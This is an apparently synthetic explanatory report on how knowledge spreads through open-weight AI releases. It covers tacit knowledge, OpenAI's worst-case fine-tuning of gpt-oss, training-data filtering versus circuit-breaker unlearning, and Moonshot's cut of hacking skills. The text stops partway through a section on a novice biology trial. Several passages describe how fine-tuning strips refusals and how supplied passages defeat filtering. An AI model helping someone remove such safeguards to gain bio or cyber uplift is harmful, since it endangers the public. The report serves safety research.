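# What safety-relevant knowledge spreads through open-weight AI model releases

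## What a model release contains and which kinds of knowledge it can carry

An AI language model is stored as a very long list of numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the model does its task well, and they then determine how it responds to what a user types. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify, whether or not its training data and code are public. Examples are Meta's Llama 4 and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The developer of a closed model, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, keeps the weights private, and users send text to a hosted service on the developer's computers and get text back.

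Open-weight releases are controversial largely because nobody can take one back. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) point out in the second *International AI Safety Report* that hosting sites can delete a model, which deters casual users, but a motivated person can still find a copy if somebody has stored or rehosted it. What the files contain therefore matters. Someone who downloads a model can use it, but it is much less clear whether they also learn how to guard it, how other people abuse it, or how to build the next one.

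Diffusion is the spread of models, methods, data or know-how from one actor to others. Two teams that start from the same public research often reach the same result independently, which is not diffusion. Because people may reach a result without a given release, arguments about harm need a baseline. Uplift is how much better people do a task with a model than with the other means they have. Marginal risk is the risk a release adds beyond what existing models and other sources already make possible. Even a low marginal risk can matter because, as Bengio and colleagues note, a series of releases that each add an acceptable amount of risk can add up to a large total.

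Knowledge also moves between closed and open models without anyone publishing or stealing weights, for example through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. The capability lag is the delay between a closed model first reaching some level of performance and an open-weight model first reaching it.

### The parts of a release

The weights are by far the largest part of a release. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion of them, of which *K2-Horizon* (2026) lists 104 billion as active, meaning the model uses only that many to process each token, or short piece of text. At one byte per weight, the files would fill 2.8 terabytes. To run, the model also needs a configuration file, which specifies how many layers it has, how large they are and how the weights fit into them, and inference code, which does the arithmetic that turns a prompt into an answer. Developers usually don't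 release the training code, which is separate and is used to make the model.

The release documentation consists of a model card, a technical report, the code and the evaluation results. The model card is a short summary of the model's purpose, limitations and test results, and the technical report is a longer paper on its design, training and results. There is normally a licence as well, though Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, doubt that licences restrain users much. Meta's terms prohibited military use, but its models were allegedly used in Chinese military work anyway.

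People often call these releases "open source", which makes it easy to overlook what developers keep private. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) uses "open-weight" for any release with downloadable weights, whether or not the training data, the training code or the procedures for filtering the data are available. Developers usually keep all three private. They also tend not to release records of failed training runs or the internal tests they chose not to write up. Özcan and colleagues observe that nobody outside the developer can rebuild the model from scratch without the data and the training code.

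A model release can omit even basic facts about the model. *Distributional Validity of a Korean Synthetic Persona Panel* (2026) compared two models as stand-ins for Korean survey respondents. The training data cutoff date was available for Google's closed Gemini 3.5 Flash, but LG AI Research had not disclosed it for its downloadable model, K-EXAONE. Developers decide separately whether to release weights and documentation. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), present incentives may also produce little openness about how developers manage the risks of open-weight models.

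A few developers publish nearly everything. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, releases its OLMo models with the training data, the training code and copies of the model saved partway through training. Outsiders can examine the data and, with enough computing power, train the model again. They cannot do either for most of the models that matter to the safety debate.

Access to closed models comes in degrees too. Bengio and colleagues arrange the options on a scale from models that nobody outside the developer can use, through chat applications and programming interfaces, to weights, data and code released without restrictions. Some services between these extremes let customers fine-tune a model, that is, train it further on a smaller set of data, while the weights stay on the provider's machines.

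### Why some knowledge does not fit in a file

Even if a developer published every file it had, outsiders would probably not know everything its engineers know. Philosophers and sociologists of science worked on this question long before language models existed, and they mostly reached this conclusion.

Codified knowledge is written down or stored in a file, so others can copy it without its author. Tacit knowledge is skill and judgement that people gain by practice, find hard to write down, and usually pass on in person. The idea of tacit knowledge goes back to the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi, who started from the premise that "we can know more than we can tell" in *The Tacit Dimension*. He argued that people can describe what they are attending to, but know many other things only by relying on them while attending to something else. When people focus on one of these details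 alone, he argued, it loses its meaning.

That claim is about minds and is hard to test, but the sociologist Harry Collins found a case where a test was possible. His paper *The TEA Set* (1974) traces how a new kind of gas laser spread from the Canadian defence laboratory that invented it to seven laboratories in Britain. The laser made a good case because success was easy to recognise from whether it produced a beam. The parts cost only £500 to £2,000, and anyone who had already built the simple version could build another in a few days. By 1974 there was a considerable literature on the laser. Yet several people Collins spoke to had tried to build one from written sources alone, and none had succeeded. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned a place with a working laser, or had taken on someone who came from one.

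Collins described what went wrong in a later interview, Physics Today's *Harry Collins on acquiring and using scientific knowledge*. The laser needs a big, heavy capacitor, which someone working from a circuit diagram naturally stood on the bench. That made the wire to the top electrode too long, and its inductance kept the laser from firing. Someone who had been to another laboratory had seen the awkward metal frame that held the capacitor close to the electrode, and built one too. The diagram was correct, but it could not show that the wire's length mattered.

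The papers weren't enough to build a working laser from, for two reasons. First, scientists deliberately withheld some information. One at the inventing laboratory told Collins that an article always contains enough to prove you have done the thing but never enough to let someone else do it. Second, the inventors didn't fully understand their own device. One laboratory passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the machining had to be very exact, which a British group found impossible. Another British group filed the shapes roughly by hand, an American group used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. A rule that forced developers to disclose more would help with the first problem but not the second, because developers can't disclose knowledge they don't realize they have.

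Collins did not claim that the barrier was absolute. A laboratory might reinvent the laser without reading anything, and authors can write better papers. He mentions one unusually thorough article, with scale drawings and manufacturers' part numbers, that an American group had started to follow. But the group first telephoned the authors, and after the call it switched the electrodes to a different material. Over longer distances the gap can last decades. Collins (2001), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire*, reports that Western laboratories took about twenty years to repeat a Russian measurement on sapphire crystals, partly because they lacked tacit knowledge.

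A laser is a small project, but MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) made the argument for a very large one in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*. They argued that if nuclear weapons design stopped and no new generation learned it from the old, later builders would partly have to reinvent it. According to the book version of the study, in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*, the first plan for the Los Alamos laboratory, in 1942, provided for six theoretical physicists, twelve experimentalists, their assistants and five secretaries. Less than three years later the laboratory had a technical staff of about 3,000, mainly because jobs the physicists had thought were simple workshop matters turned out to be hard.

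Building an atomic bomb was still slow for later programmes that could draw on the American work. The Soviet team had a detailed description of the first American bomb from the spy Klaus Fuchs, but needed four years, slightly longer than the original project. The British had people who had worked at Los Alamos. In 1944 the British planned an atomic research establishment of fewer than 400 people, but by the start of 1952 they employed more than 5,000 non-industrial staff.

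Tacit knowledge probably accounts for less of this than the raw numbers suggest. Both countries also had to build up the industry that makes the nuclear material, and the British programme had to compete with other parts of its own government for skilled staff. The study also relies on interviews with nearly fifty current and retired weapons-laboratory staff, and MacKenzie concedes that some of the designers' testimony served a campaign against a ban on nuclear testing. The biggest problem for the thesis is that the first tests of the overseas programmes all seem to have worked. MacKenzie also allows that later teams can learn from an earlier success how hard the task is, that neighbouring civilian industries can supply some of the skill, and that there may be cruder and simpler routes. The evidence still supports the moderate claim that a good description shortens the work but leaves much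 of it to do. Biosecurity specialists dispute how far that holds for laboratory biology, and the slow attempts to reproduce OpenAI's GPT-3 raised the same question about AI.

Weights are the working model itself, whereas a paper about a laser only describes the device. Only one British laboratory in Collins's study bought a finished laser, and it did so after failing to build its own. Downloading weights is like that purchase, except that it costs almost nothing and produces an exact copy. Copying the weights takes no tacit skill, but building a different model does, as does carrying out in the physical world something the model has described.

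### Three subjects and four places

Safety-relevant knowledge covers at least three subjects, which spread differently. They are capabilities (what models can do and how to make them do it), misuse (what people try to misuse models for, and how) and safeguards. Model-level safeguards are protections trained into the weights, such as a tendency to refuse certain requests, so they come with the download. The operator runs system-level safeguards around the model, such as input filters, monitoring or account checks, and these stay on the operator's servers. Developers can also use training-data filtering, which removes hazardous material from the data before the model learns from it.

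Knowledge on any of these subjects can be in the weights, where the model uses it to answer, or in the documents, where people read it. It may also be in neither, but anyone with the files can discover it by experiment. Some knowledge stays with the engineers or in the usage records of a hosted service, which are the prompts, outputs and account data its operator can see.

| Subject | In the weights | In the documents | Obtainable by studying the weights | Held only by people or operators |
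|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | The ability to write working computer code | The model's design and its test scores | How well the model does a task its developer never tested, after fine-tuning | An engineer's sense of when a training run is going wrong |
| Safeguards | A trained tendency to refuse harmful requests | A description of the refusal training | How much further training the refusals survive | The settings of the filters on the hosted version |
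| Misuse | General knowledge of how common frauds work, learned from public text | The categories of misuse that the developer tested for | Which categories of harmful request the model still answers | Usage records of what people actually attempted |

A software company in Brazil, for example, might download a model of Kimi K3's class along with its technical report. K3 can fairly be called "frontier-class", though this depends somewhat on the test. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) ranks K3 third overall at its release on a widely used index of AI performance. *K2-Horizon* reports results on a harder and narrower task, finding errors in mathematical papers. K3 caught 48.8 per cent of the known errors, against 77.4 per cent for GPT-6 Astra, a closed model released some weeks after K3.

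Once the download finishes, the company permanently owns everything in the table's first column. Moonshot can't switch the model off or quietly change it, whereas a hosted model may change from one month to the next. The company can fine-tune the model on Brazilian legal documents. It also keeps the model's refusals unless it removes them. Its engineers learn the model's design from the report, along with the scores the developer chose to publish, and they can work out a good deal of what the report omits by patiently running their own tests.

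A company that downloads the weights may still be unable to run the model. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) dates the publication of K3's weights to eleven days after hosted access opened, on 16 July 2026, and argues that even publication overstates who has effective access, because using the model depends on memory, the number of specialised chips and the work of fitting it into existing systems. The company also lacks the training data, people who would know what to do with that data, and the filters and account checks that surround the hosted version. If it offers the model to its own customers, it will have to build those filters and checks itself, and it will start with no usage records and no view of what Moonshot's users have already tried.

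The company also learns that the design works. According to MacKenzie, the Soviet bomb team repeated most of the American calculations and experiments, but Fuchs's material gave it the confidence to pursue fewer approaches in parallel. A developer that reads a good technical report can avoid the same kind of search, even if the report never mentions the approaches that failed.

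## Hazardous know-how stored in the weights, and how far filtering keeps it out

Nobody can take back an open-weight release, so any hazardous knowledge in the weights stays in circulation. A developer can train the model to refuse to share that knowledge, try to erase it after training, or keep it out of the training data. How well each method works depends mostly on how the knowledge got into the weights.

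### How training leaves knowledge in the weights

A language model gains most of its knowledge in pretraining, the first stage of training, which uses a huge body of text. The model predicts the next token in a passage, and the training program then adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct token more likely. Knowing some virology makes it much easier to predict the next word in a virology textbook, for a model as well as for a person. After trillions of tokens, the weights store a great many facts, most of which nobody specifically set out to teach.

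Each fact a model learns depends on many of its weights, and each weight contributes to many facts, so a developer can't search the file for a topic and delete it. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, the evidence so far is that models acquire most of their core knowledge in pretraining and that this knowledge is hard to remove or substantially change afterwards.

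After pretraining, developers also train the model on tasks, such as repairing a faulty program. In reinforcement learning, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes attempts like the successful ones more likely. The weights then hold skills as well as facts. A model can learn by practice to check its work or to try a different tool when one fails, even if no document it has read explains how. A filter that only checks documents will miss these skills.

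Refusal training also comes late in development. It rewards the model for declining certain requests but doesn't require the weights to lose the underlying facts. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes Jain and colleagues as saying that fine-tuning usually adds only a thin "wrapper" over what the model can already do, and that a little more fine-tuning brings the hidden ability back. Anyone who holds the weights can undo the refusals, and thousands of modified text models with their safeguards disabled already exist. An open-weight model's refusal rate is therefore a poor measure of what a determined person could get out of it.

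### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Before OpenAI released its two open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, other developers had estimated the danger of their open releases by reporting how often the model refused unsafe requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, object that this measures the model as released, whereas a determined attacker will use a modified one. So before the release, OpenAI's researchers did what such an attacker might do. They removed the refusals from the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, and trained copies of it to be as capable as possible in biology and in hacking. They did not release those copies.

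OpenAI assumed an attacker who knows machine learning well, can collect specialist data and can spend more than a million dollars on computing, but couldn't train a model like gpt-oss from scratch. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models and reviewed the method for OpenAI, describes a worse case that OpenAI's threat model did not include. A biology start-up could retrain the model heavily for its own purposes and publish the new weights, and an attacker could then start from those weights and skip most of the expense.

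The biology tests mostly covered the obstacles that stop people in practice. In ProtocolQA, the model had to find errors in laboratory protocols (step-by-step instructions for experiments). OpenAI built another test, TroubleshootingBench, from 52 protocols that PhD biologists had used themselves and that don't appear online. A set of long written questions covered the stages of creating a biological threat. A multiple-choice test covered tacit knowledge and troubleshooting, including some answers that a person might only find by tracking down a paper's authors or knowing people in the field.

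"Tacit knowledge" is a generous name for what that last test measures, because anything that fits into an answer key is codified by definition. The overlong wire in Collins's laser would have made a good question, but only after somebody had realised that its length mattered. A high score shows that the model knows things scientists rarely publish. Trials with people are needed to find out whether its answers help someone at a laboratory bench.

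On the long-answer test, the released model scored about zero because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned version exceeded the expert baseline of roughly 20 per cent. The fine-tuned version still did worse than the experts at debugging protocols, even though the team had given it extra training on that task.

OpenAI mainly compared fine-tuned gpt-oss with a version of o3, its own closed model, that did not refuse requests. Gpt-oss did worse on three of these four tests. On the fourth, which covers tacit knowledge and troubleshooting, the two were about a point apart. Wallace and colleagues write that gpt-oss was one point ahead, while Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, reports it as 1.2 points behind. The order hardly matters, because some of the study's tests have confidence intervals several points wide. More importantly,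 Zhang notes that the best open and closed models all came within five points of OpenAI's estimate of 80 per cent for human experts.

OpenAI also ran four outside tests with SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks. On average, fine-tuned gpt-oss scored about the same as o3 and about three to five points higher than DeepSeek R1, a Chinese open-weight model, when R1 could browse the web.

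The marginal risk of releasing gpt-oss depends on how it compares with other open-weight models. On most of the biology tests, some other open-weight model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss as released. After the extra training, gpt-oss was generally the strongest of the group, but this comparison overstates its lead because DeepSeek's model and the others didn't get the same training. With that training, they would probably score higher than the study shows, which would make the added risk from gpt-oss smaller and the total risk from open models larger.

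Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to removing the model's refusals and letting it browse the web. The expensive specialist training added rather little. Much of what the attacker gained was already in the weights or on the internet.

The researchers also trained the model on hacking, using 264 "capture the flag" challenges, in which the player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. They kept the professional-level challenges for the final test, along with five simulated networks in which an attacker has to chain several steps together. This time, practice raised the professional score by less than the margin of error, and every version of gpt-oss scored below o3. No model succeeded on the simulated networks without hints.

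The original model never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. Most of its failures had little to do with security. It managed its time badly, misused its tools and abandoned promising approaches too early. The team estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional challenge to solve three-quarters of them. That might suit someone searching code in private, but it would probably deter an intruder trying to stay unnoticed on a live system.

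Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a small amount of new biological capability but would not significantly advance the frontier. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and decided that even the fine-tuned model fell short of "High" capability in both areas. In biology, "High" means that a model can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the models.

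Outsiders can't fully check that decision, because OpenAI has not published clear criteria for what counts as High. METR asked for them, and OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology, which it did not share. The request was one of METR's 17 recommendations, nine of which OpenAI says it adopted. METR could propose only changes that would take up to 14 business days, and it worked under a nondisclosure agreement that gave OpenAI approval over the published review. As METR points out, o3 had already beaten the expert baselines on three of four biology tests, all but ProtocolQA, so scoring below o3 is less reassuring than it sounds.

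The study is still much better evidence than a refusal rate, but by its own account it could soon go out of date. It predicted that even small open models might reach High if progress continued at a similar pace, and it warned developers to consider absolute as well as marginal risk.

### Filtering the training data

If a model's refusals can be removed while it keeps the hazardous knowledge, the obvious alternative is never to teach it that knowledge. OpenAI tried a version of this with gpt-oss. It reused the filters it had built for GPT-4o to remove material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear hazards, and it cut several biology datasets to about half their size.

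If the filtering had made much difference, OpenAI's closed model o4-mini should have been better at biology than gpt-oss, because the two had similar general ability and OpenAI had not cut o4-mini's biology data in the same way. But once the researchers had removed the refusals from both models, their biology scores were about the same. Wallace and colleagues saw no easy gains from filtering, though they suggest that attackers might not gain much either by putting more biology text back in. They did not test restoring the documents that the filters had removed.

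Halving a dataset may remove too little, because if twenty documents explain a fact, a model will probably still learn it from ten. O'Brien and colleagues at the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford tried a much stricter filter and described it in enough detail for others to repeat.

Working with truly hazardous material would have been risky, so the researchers targeted a proxy. They used an existing collection of 24,453 documents on biology with both peaceful and harmful uses, along with a multiple-choice test on the same subjects. The questions are harmless, but a model that can't answer them is unlikely to know related material that is more dangerous.

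The filter has two stages. For the first, a language model drew up a list of key terms from the collection. A simple program then scanned all the training documents and passed those with fewer than two of the terms. This step took very little computing and cleared about 92 per cent of the pretraining documents. For the second stage, the team trained a small language model on nearly 200,000 labelled examples to tell hazardous biology from ordinary biology and general text. This model checked only the documents that the word list had caught, and discarded those that scored above a set threshold. The filtering took less than one per cent of the computing used to train the models.

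The researchers also tried a blunter filter that removed every pretraining document the word list flagged, about 8 per cent of the total. Both filters tended to remove too much, including a good deal of harmless biology.

The researchers then trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens of text. Because the models differed only in their data and safeguards, any gap in their knowledge of the hazardous topics must come from those differences. OpenAI's comparison of gpt-oss with o4-mini was much less controlled, since those models differed in many other ways.

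The original multiple-choice test could overstate what a model knew, because always picking the longest answer got 46 per cent right, compared with 25 per cent for guessing at random among the four options. The team dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. It also made a harder version that scores each possible answer separately, so that the model can't compare them. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance.

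Filtering caused no detectable loss of general ability. The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on standard tests of other school and university subjects, common sense and reading comprehension. These tests could miss narrower losses, and O'Brien and colleagues accept that removing so much data may have effects that standard benchmarks don't detect. The models were also small and fairly weak. Kimi K3 has about 400 times as many weights. Larger models may learn more from each document, and nobody has shown that the same filtering would keep hazardous knowledge out of them equally well.

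In the most important test, the team tried to put the knowledge back by training the filtered models further on the collection of hazardous-proxy documents, for 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The models still showed substantial resistance. Earlier safeguards added after pretraining consistently failed within several hundred steps, so this was more than a tenfold improvement.

Still, 10,000 steps isn't much in absolute terms. The attack took about 17 hours on two high-end chips, and anyone who can manage that could probably run it for longer. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that an attacker would find good data harder to get than computing power. The proxy documents and their tests cost more than $200,000 to produce, and dangerous material should take more expertise to assemble. If they are right, filtering works by making the attacker redo the work of specialists.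 They also say that nobody yet understands how the effort of building such a dataset relates to the damage it could do.

That argument is weaker where the missing data is already public and well organised, as it is for genomic models, which learn from DNA sequences instead of ordinary text. The developers of the best-known example, Evo 2 from the Arc Institute in California, left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group of organisms that includes animals and plants. But researchers routinely publish viral genomes so that others can track outbreaks and design vaccines, so the excluded genomes remain easy to find. The wider evidence on narrow exclusions is also discouraging. *Open Technical Problems* concludes that filtering out an entire scientific or engineering domain can build a more durable safeguard, but cites Wei and colleagues (2025) as a sign that filtering out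 a niche science topic does not.

Filtering also fails if someone supplies the missing information in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues took the abstracts of 1,000 biology papers and wrote a question about each that a non-expert would find hard without the abstract and trivial with it. With the abstract in the prompt, the filtered models and the unfiltered model all did well. Filtering had removed facts about dangerous biology, but the models could still understand and use information given in the prompt.

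This is a serious gap now that models routinely search the web. O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person could run the same search, so the model adds little in these cases. That seems right for a single fact stated plainly in one abstract. It is less convincing when the answer is scattered over dozens of technical papers that a novice would struggle to find, follow and combine.

Filtering also doesn't work for every kind of bad behaviour. Other researchers have filtered out toxic and generally harmful text, and some of their models became easier to trick into harmful answers than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works better on knowledge than on tendencies. A model can't state a precise technical fact it has never encountered, and such facts come from a small part of the training data. Being rude or trying to comply with a harmful request requires no special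 facts, and a model may need some exposure to bad behaviour to recognise and avoid it.

Several large developers say they filter their pretraining data, but when the paper *Deep Ignorance* was published, none had given precise details of what they removed, how they removed it or how they checked the result. Other developers could learn from these announcements that filtering was considered worthwhile, but not how to do it. O'Brien and colleagues released the code and models from *Deep Ignorance* and withheld only the dataset of filtered-out documents.

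### Erasing knowledge after training

Filtering has to happen before the most expensive stage of training, and a developer that discovers a mistake later may have to start again. Unlearning would avoid this by removing particular knowledge from a finished model while keeping the rest.

O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with circuit breaking, one of the strongest methods of this type. Circuit breaking trains small additions to the weights to keep the model's internal activity the same on harmless text, and to change it so much on hazardous text that the model can no longer use what it has learned. They also tried a variant in which the developer disturbs the model's internal activity to bring out the unwanted knowledge, then trains against the result.

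| Test | Filtered training data | Circuit breaking |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions on the hazardous topics | Knows less than the unfiltered model | Slightly better than filtering |
| The harder version, with each answer scored separately | About chance | Slightly worse than filtering |
| Further training on unrelated text | No change | Quickly stops working |
| Further training on the hazardous-proxy documents | Substantial resistance for 10,000 steps | Fails far sooner |
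| Relevant passage supplied in the prompt | Fails | Resists |
| Further training and a supplied passage together | Fails | Fails |

The third row is the most damaging result for unlearning. The researchers trained the models on Wikipedia text with no particular connection to dangerous biology, and the protection that circuit breaking had provided soon disappeared. That text can't have taught the models virology, so the knowledge must still have been in the weights. A company that adapted such a model to its own business could remove the safeguard without meaning to or noticing.

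Filtering and circuit breaking have different weaknesses, so combining them helps. A filtered model with circuit breaking resisted prompt-based attacks and disturbances of its internal activity better than a model with filtering alone. But no model, even with both defences, withstood an attacker who trained it further and also supplied the relevant text.

The team also tried teaching the model false biology, so that an attacker would have to correct errors as well as fill gaps. They had another model rewrite the hazardous-proxy documents to include mistakes, then added the false versions to the training data. This gave no convincing benefit over filtering alone, and fine-tuning on the false documents often raised scores on the hazardous topics. The researchers suspect that the false documents made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better on the tests.

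Filtering is now widely seen as the more durable method. The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), an AI safety research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, describes careful curation and filtering of training data as the safeguard that is currently hardest to remove after release. It lists reliable unlearning as a method researchers still need to develop.

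### Why hacking skill is harder to filter out

The encouraging results for filtering come from biology, where hazardous knowledge is fairly separate from the rest of the field. Details of dangerous viruses appear in a small share of the scientific literature, and a model can explain photosynthesis or help analyse a blood test without them.

Hacking is much harder to separate from ordinary programming. To find a vulnerability, someone reads code, works out what it will do with unexpected input, and looks for places where that differs from what its author intended. Debugging is almost the same work, and defenders have to find the same flaws before attackers do. A developer could remove every document about hacking from the training data and still produce a model capable of hacking by training it to be very good at code. *Open Technical Problems* lists this as an unsolved problem for filtering.

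The failures of gpt-oss support the same conclusion. Most came from a lack of general competence at long tasks, which developers work hard to fix because customers want models that can finish them. As developers succeed, models get better at hacking even if no one trains them for it.

Moonshot provided the first large test of this in October 2026 with Kimi K3.1 Pro, an upgrade of Kimi K3. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model went live on Moonshot's own services on 23 October, with the weights due by 4 November. According to The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model*, Moonshot found that material on cyberattacks had got into the mid-training text and the reinforcement-learning tasks, some of which involved looking for vulnerabilities. Mid-training is a stage between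 pretraining and the final training on tasks. Moonshot removed the cyberattack material from both stages and kept the general coding material.

To measure the effect, Moonshot compared the released model with a similar build trained without these cuts. The unfiltered build solved 90.5 per cent of the tasks in an in-house test of finding and exploiting software flaws, and the released model solved 81.0 per cent. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* notes that nobody has independently verified the results.

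Taken at face value, the results show that filtering had some effect, since the released model failed 19 per cent of tasks and the unfiltered build failed 9.5 per cent. But the original K3 had solved only 33.3 per cent, so the upgrade still added about 48 points with filtering, compared with about 57 without it. Removing the material most obviously about hacking reduced the gain by roughly a sixth. General coding ability probably accounts for much of the remaining gain. By Moonshot's own figures, K3.1 Pro scored 65.7 per cent on a test of coding agents, ahead of GPT-6 Astra and within a point of Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 5.5.

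The 81 per cent figure also describes the model as Moonshot trained it. Wallace and colleagues' objection to refusal rates applies here too, since an attacker doesn't have to use the released version. They could train the model further on security tasks, and the resistance O'Brien and colleagues measured for biological facts may not carry over to a skill so close to what the model already does well. A fair test would be to fine-tune the filtered model for hacking and measure how quickly it catches up with the unfiltered build.

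Moonshot said it wanted only to avoid extending "the absolute frontier of cyber capability" with its open weights. By its own count it succeeded, because DeepSeek's open-weight V4.1-Flash scored 85.7 per cent on the same test. The unfiltered build would have beaten that score. Moonshot was using marginal risk as a release rule, and Bengio and colleagues pointed out in the *International AI Safety Report* that small increases add up. On Moonshot's test, the share of tasks solved by the company's own models rose from a third to four-fifths in about three months.

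Filtering that makes a model worse at finding software flaws hinders the people who fix them as well as attackers. Moonshot argues that open-weight models let more organisations inspect and secure their own software, including old systems that get little attention.

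## Hands-on skill that a downloaded model does not supply

Someone who gets dangerous biological information from a model still has to use it in a laboratory. How much the released weights help an attacker depends on whether good advice can replace years of practice. If it can't, the weights help much less than one would expect from the model's test scores. Researchers were arguing about this long before language models existed, but only recently began to test it with people.

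### Why some experts think skill is the main barrier

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies weapons proliferation at George Mason University, argues in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014) that bioweapons programmes have struggled mainly with expertise and organisation, even when they had the information and materials. Living material is unpredictable, so working with it takes judgement built up over years. A weapon also takes several kinds of specialist, who must share what they learn with each other. Secrecy makes this harder, because a covert programme tends to keep its staff apart and can't easily ask outsiders for help.

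One case in Kathleen Vogel's *Phantom Menace or Looming Danger?* (2013) is a team that in 2002 built a virus from its published genetic sequence. The work alarmed many people because the method looked easy to copy. Vogel found that an important preparation depended on practised skill that the written method didn't convey.

The usual example of a failed biological weapons programme is that of Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese religious group that released a nerve agent on the Tokyo underground in 1995. The group was rich, it could read the published science, and a member with graduate training in virology ran its biological work. It tried to produce a toxin and failed. In 1993 it sprayed bacteria from a rooftop in Tokyo. Neighbours complained about the smell, but nobody is known to have fallen ill, and later genetic analysis matched the bacteria to a weakened strain used in animal vaccines.

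Aum's failure is weaker evidence for the skill barrier than it first appears. The group sprayed the wrong strain at least partly because it lacked information, which a model can supply. Aum also made a nerve agent, so it was capable of some difficult technical work. It's hard to tell from one group how much of the trouble came from missing skill and how much from bad organisation.

The opposing view is that tacit knowledge doesn't stay tacit. Suppliers sell kits that replace a delicate procedure with a few measured steps. Companies make and sequence DNA to order, and videos show what a technique should look like. A model might go further by answering questions about what went wrong, as an experienced colleague would. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites evidence that frontier models can accurately guide a user through recovering a live virus from commercially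 made DNA, though the user must still be able to follow the guidance.

Machines can also take over some of the handling. *ABC-Bench* (2026), which tests AI systems on biology tasks that also need software skills, reports that OpenAI's o4-mini wrote a protocol and ran it on a liquid-handling robot, which joined pieces of DNA. Somebody has to own the robot and set it up, but they need much less manual skill. None of this provides the stable team that Ben Ouagrham-Gormley describes, though it may reduce the number of specialists the team needs.

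### What a written troubleshooting test measures

The best-known test of whether models can give this sort of help is the Virology Capabilities Test, developed by SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety. Virologists wrote the questions, which cover laboratory methods and experiments that have gone wrong but leave out explicitly hazardous material. Each question has four to ten statements, and the model must select all the correct ones and no others. A model guessing at random on each statement would get a four-statement question right one time in 16 and a ten-statement question right one time in 1,024.

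Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives recent scores for open-weight models. Reflection, an American company, compared Beam, its first open-weight model, with 12 other open models on this test and three similar ones. For the virology test, it used the 107 text-only questions in the July 2026 version and left out 172 that require images.

| Test | Subject | Expert reference | Beam | Highest of the 13 models |
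|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | Routine laboratory work and troubleshooting | 33% | 48.5% | 59.3% (Kimi K3) |
| World-Class Biology | Interpreting research findings | 14% | 37.9% | 47.9% (Kimi K3) |
| Virology Capabilities Test, text only | Virology methods and troubleshooting | 21.1% | 52% | 56.4% (GLM-5.2) |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | Laboratory work with pathogens of biosecurity concern | 31% | 61% | 61% (Beam) |

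Anyone can therefore download a model that outscores specialists on all four tests. Closed models reached that level earlier. In early 2025, according to METR (2026), OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94 per cent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties.

The comparison with experts somewhat favors the models. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that the experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and could use anything except language models and colleagues. In Collins's study of lasers, the method that worked was asking someone who had already built one. However, the virology scores may understate the knowledge in a downloaded model, because a refusal counts as a wrong answer.

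The bigger problem is that the expert who wrote the question has already noticed that something went wrong, decided which details matter, described them in the right vocabulary and listed some possible explanations. A novice looking at a dish of cells may not know whether they look normal. Presenting the problem more realistically also makes it harder for models. *LABBench2* (2026), a harder version of an older set of biology tests, uses open-ended answers and more realistic contexts, and accuracy fell by 26 to 46 per cent compared with the older version, depending on the model.

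Even a perfect score would not cover the physical work, such as keeping a sample sterile or repeating a delicate step consistently. Developers have had to make decisions without knowing how much this work matters. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices trying to develop biological weapons.

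### A randomised trial at the bench

The best direct evidence is a trial of 153 novices, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). Vogel sat on the trial's advisory board, and the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, partly funded it.

In the summer of 2025, the participants came to a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Most were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet with AI tools blocked. The models ran without safety classifiers, filters that can block hazardous questions, so those filters can't explain the results.

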